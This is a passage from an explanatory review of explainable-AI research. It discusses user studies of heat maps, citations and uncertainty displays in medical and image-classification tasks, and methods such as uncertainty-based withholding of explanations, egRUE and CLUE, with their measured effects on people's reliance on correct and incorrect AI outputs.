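Every group did worse than the 50% expected by chance at recognising the network's mistakes about dogs. But the columns for errors are misleading by themselves, because a person who rejected every label would score 100% on them. People who saw Extremal Perturbation maps of dogs accepted 73% of the labels, compared with 67% for people who saw only the confidence, so they accepted more correct labels but also more wrong ones. People who saw the salient-object maps, which contained no information about the classifier, rejected more labels, so they caught more errors but also rejected more correct labels.

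On ImageNet, the nearest examples improved people's performance in both columns. They helped because they gave people something to compare with the picture. In one case, the network had labelled a picture "lorikeet", and the examples showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. For dogs, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one, and most people could not tell the two apart.

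Confident errors were the hardest to catch. When the network was wrong but at least 80% confident, people who saw only its confidence noticed 43% of the errors on ImageNet and 26% on dogs. People shown Grad-CAM noticed 40% and 20%. Results on adversarial images also differed between the datasets. On ImageNet, seeing the nearest examples raised people's accuracy by about four points, to 75%, while on dogs people did best with no explanation.

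Nguyen and colleagues chose pictures so that the network was often wrong despite high confidence, which is rarer in practice. After reweighting the results to match the full ImageNet data, they estimated that people would judge 84.8% of labels correctly from the confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. A rule that accepts every label above 55% confidence and rejects the rest would judge 80.8% correctly. Most of the benefit of the heat maps probably comes from easy pictures that the network classified correctly, where Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy from 92% to 98%. Heat maps can therefore improve decisions overall without helping people find errors.

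### Accepting good and bad advice

Other studies find that giving reasons can make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions alone and with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. A citation does not describe the model's computation, and the answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the study does not show what effect a faithful explanation would have had.

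In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Across all types, they trusted half of the incorrect ones. Heat maps led physicians to make the most false diagnoses. Even with the best format, which combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false.

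*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. The drop reflects the combined effect of the model and its explanations, so it does not show that the explanations caused any of it.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a more encouraging study by Senoner and colleagues, in which domain experts with heat maps were more likely both to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Expertise may explain why the result differs from the one with dog pictures, since an expert knows which features the model should use. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from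 explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. It also cites evidence that radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the individual image than with ones based on typical examples, the reverse of Nguyen and colleagues' result on ImageNet.

Written explanations have the same weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study of visual puzzles, found that when the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time, whether or not they read an explanation.

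Researchers often score such studies in a way that penalises sensible decisions, as Jessica Hullman pointed out on a statistics blog in 2023. They count it as overreliance whenever someone follows advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor alone would be right 60% of the time and correctly judges that a model is right 80% of the time on such cases. Following the model is the better choice, but the study will record overreliance in one case out of five. A fairer test would assess whether the person made good use of the information available at the time.

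A program could also look for errors instead of a person. Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this at three sites with two network designs and three explanation methods. They conclude that overlap between a heat map and the area annotators marked is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. A model can base its prediction on the diseased area and still get the diagnosis wrong.

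Telling people how uncertain the model is does not reliably help either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words led people to agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relationships between statements led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, perhaps because they relied on the marks instead.

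### Withholding explanations

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose using uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any:

1. Estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty. If it is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training.
2. Otherwise, estimate the aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity in the data. If it is high, give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case with a different outcome.
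3. If both are low, give feature attributions, such as SHAP values.

They estimate the two kinds of uncertainty in several ways. One trains $K$ models and compares their predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Write $H$ for entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, and $\bar{p}$ for the average prediction. Then

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad \text{epistemic} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

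If two models both give "wolf" and "husky" a probability of 50%, the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If one model is certain of "wolf" and the other is certain of "husky", the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the average confidence cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

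Zhu and colleagues expect counterfactual explanations to work well for ambiguous inputs, because a case with the opposite label is likely to be nearby. Their counterfactual is the closest training example whose label differs from the prediction, so it is always a real case. They expect SHAP to work well where the classes are clearly separate, because small changes to the input should then have little effect on the attributions. To measure instability, they sample 30 inputs $x'$ within a distance of 0.1 from $x$ and take the largest relative change in the attributions $\phi$:

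$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

They tested these expectations on ten small tables of data, with between 150 and 596 examples each, on subjects such as breast cancer, heart disease and types of glass. The classifier labelled each input by a vote among its seven nearest training examples. If the proposal is right, aleatoric uncertainty should correlate negatively with the distance to the counterfactual and positively with the instability of SHAP. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the ten datasets:

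| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Distance to the counterfactual | Instability of SHAP | Instability of SHAP without the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | −0.89 to −0.45 | −0.31 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.68 |
| Distance to the centre of each class | −0.73 to −0.04 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| A random forest of 100 decision trees | −0.69 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.07 to 0.44 |

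Most of the correlations have the expected sign. The strong ones in the top left cell follow almost directly from how the estimate is calculated, because it is high when an input's neighbours have different labels, and one of those neighbours is then likely to be the counterfactual. The forest's estimates measure the forest's own uncertainty, but the explanations are of the nearest-neighbour classifier. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, removing the inputs with high epistemic uncertainty strengthened the link between ambiguity and unstable SHAP values on eight of the ten datasets. With the forest's estimate, it weakened the link on five and strengthened it on four.

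There is less evidence for withholding explanations. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations the rule would reject at each threshold and examine the most uncertain input in each of two datasets. For a glass sample, SHAP ranked barium content and refractive index as the most important features, and a plot of these two features showed that the sample was an outlier. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the explanation should be rejected. But the explanation was also useful, because it identified two measurements on which the sample was unusual.

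The second case was a handwritten digit. They trained the network on only 2,000 images to limit its accuracy, and they judged the counterfactual for the most uncertain digit to be meaningless. They did not measure the faithfulness of any explanation or test the rule on users.

### Faithful explanations of ignorant models

Zhu and colleagues argue for withholding explanations on grounds of relevance. An explanation describes the model, and the model is unreliable in parts of the input space where it had little data. This is a good reason not to use the explanation to learn about the world, but it does not make the explanation unfaithful.

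Models A and B fit the same data but return 1 and 11 for the unfamiliar input (1, 0). Epistemic uncertainty is high because the models disagree, but each still has exact attributions. If a developer averages the two models, the output is 6, and an attribution of 6 to $x_1$ is exact for the average but doesn't show that $x_1$ contributes 6 in reality.

Epistemic uncertainty may also make explanations unstable, since training with a different random seed could produce a model with different attributions. Zhu and colleagues report how stability varies with aleatoric uncertainty, but they don't report how it varies with epistemic uncertainty. Unstable explanations can still be faithful. For example, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps where $x_1 = x_2$, but it is faithful to the function on both sides.

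Zhu and colleagues suggest replacing the explanation with the message "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". A lack of training is a reason to doubt the answer "wolf", but it does not explain why the model answered "wolf" and not "husky". The user also still sees the prediction. If a model has had too little training on similar inputs for its explanation to be worth reading, its prediction needs at least as strong a warning.

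Withholding explanations also hides the cases that a developer most needs to see. When a diagnostic model moves to a new hospital, the scans on which it is most uncertain may be the ones that reveal its reliance on something like laterality markers. One solution is to show the clinician a warning and log the explanations for the developer. A clinician who sees an attribution for an uncertain prediction may assume that the model had good reasons, which *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes as a false sense of confidence. The developer already knows that something may be wrong and is looking for the cause.

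### When the uncertainty estimate fails

The rule works only if the estimate is high for unfamiliar inputs, and many estimates are not. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, trained classifiers on retinal scans and tested whether various estimates could separate familiar scans from other images. The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one:

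| Estimate | Scans from another source, same conditions | Scans of conditions not in the training data | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Posterior network, epistemic uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| egRUE, the researchers' own method | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Judged by entropy, the classifier tended to be more certain about diseases missing from its training data than about those in it. The posterior network, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, did slightly worse than chance at detecting that chest X-rays were not retinal images. With either estimate, Zhu and colleagues' rule would often show explanations it should withhold. The user would then see an explanation that had apparently passed a safety check, which could be worse than having no rule.

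egRUE did very well here, but no estimate can detect a difference that is missing from the information it uses. The cat on snow has the same feature values as the husky, so any uncertainty estimate calculated from the wolf model's two features must treat the two animals alike. The same happens in a larger network if its internal features for an unfamiliar object match those for a familiar one and the estimate depends only on those features.

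A formal guarantee does not remove the problem. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels $C(x)$ that contains the true class with a chosen probability:

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This holds only if the new input comes from the same source as the examples that set the threshold, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes. A retinal classifier given a chest X-ray can return only sets of retinal conditions, none of which is correct.

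### Error bars on an explanation

An explanation can be uncertain even if the prediction is not. LIME and most SHAP programs rely on random samples, so their attributions can vary from run to run. Slack and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, propose reporting each attribution as a distribution, from which a program can calculate an interval.

Model B shows what such an interval covers. Its interventional SHAP value for $x_1$ at (1, 1) is 5.5. A program can estimate it by drawing random examples from the data and measuring how the output changes when it sets their $x_1$ to 1. The change is 11 if the example has $x_1 = 0$ and 0 if it has $x_1 = 1$. The two cases are equally likely, so after $n$ draws the standard error is

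$$\frac{5.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.55 after 100 draws and 0.055 after 10,000. With enough draws, the interval shrinks to almost nothing, but the data still give no reason to prefer model B to model A, for which the same value is 0.5. A narrow interval means only that the program has calculated the SHAP value precisely, not that the model is right, that another model trained on the same data would give a similar value, or that a SHAP value is the right quantity to look at.

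Error bars are still worth showing. If two features have attributions of 0.30 and 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10, their order may be due to sampling error and could mislead a user who acts on it, even when the prediction is reliable.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

Other methods try to explain the uncertainty itself. Wang and colleagues' egRUE trains a second network, a decoder, to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal features. The decoder learns from the same data as the classifier, so it should make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the rebuilt value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is that feature's share of the absolute attributions for the prediction, the uncertainty is

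$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the uncertainty. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said the entry was insufficient because one would have to know how much he smoked. An attribution for the prediction might also have highlighted smoking, but as a reason for the diagnosis rather than a gap in the data.

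Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine predictions about blood cells, six of which were wrong. The experts could see the uncertainty score but still agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. They then saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty. This tended to lower their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty and raise it in correct ones. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed, and in four responses the experts became more confident in the error. Five experts are too few to establish how common these effects are.

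Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, explain uncertainty in words. Their method, CLUE, takes a claim and two pieces of evidence and works in three steps:

1. Measure the language model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. Use the model's attention to find pairs of passages that matter to its answer, and have another language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
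3. Give the three most important pairs to the first model, which writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input, as Siegel and colleagues had done for explanations of answers. They calculated the correlation between the size of the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. For three language models on two datasets, ordinary prompting gave correlations between −0.13 and −0.03. The best version of CLUE, which also steers the model's attention towards the selected passages, gave correlations between 0.02 and 0.10.

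That is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation would score just as well if it attributed an increase in the model's certainty to a contradiction that had reduced it. The labels in the second step are another weak point. GPT-4o supplied them in the main experiments, and it may interpret a pair of passages differently from the model whose uncertainty CLUE is explaining.

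Twelve people ranked explanations from ordinary prompting and from two versions of CLUE. A CLUE version came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random rankings would have put a CLUE version first 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The raters' preference for CLUE was therefore modest for helpfulness and negligible for overall quality.

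Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether such explanations improve decisions. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI verdict of true or false and a certainty score. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read CLUE explanations of the uncertainty, another read explanations that argued for the verdict, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research:

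| | Explanation of the uncertainty | Explanation of the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People who read about the AI's uncertainty used fewer of its wrong verdicts, but they also used fewer of its correct ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. In one example, the AI judged a claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty, and the explanation listed one reason that raised this certainty and two that lowered it.

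The documents mattered more than the explanations. Participants said they relied on the documents for 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source, and those who trusted the AI less used them more. Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the documents, which is a problem if the explanation is wrong. Making the documents easy to reach seems to have helped. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside pages. In this study, the text opened next to the verdict, and 64% of participants read both documents for every claim.
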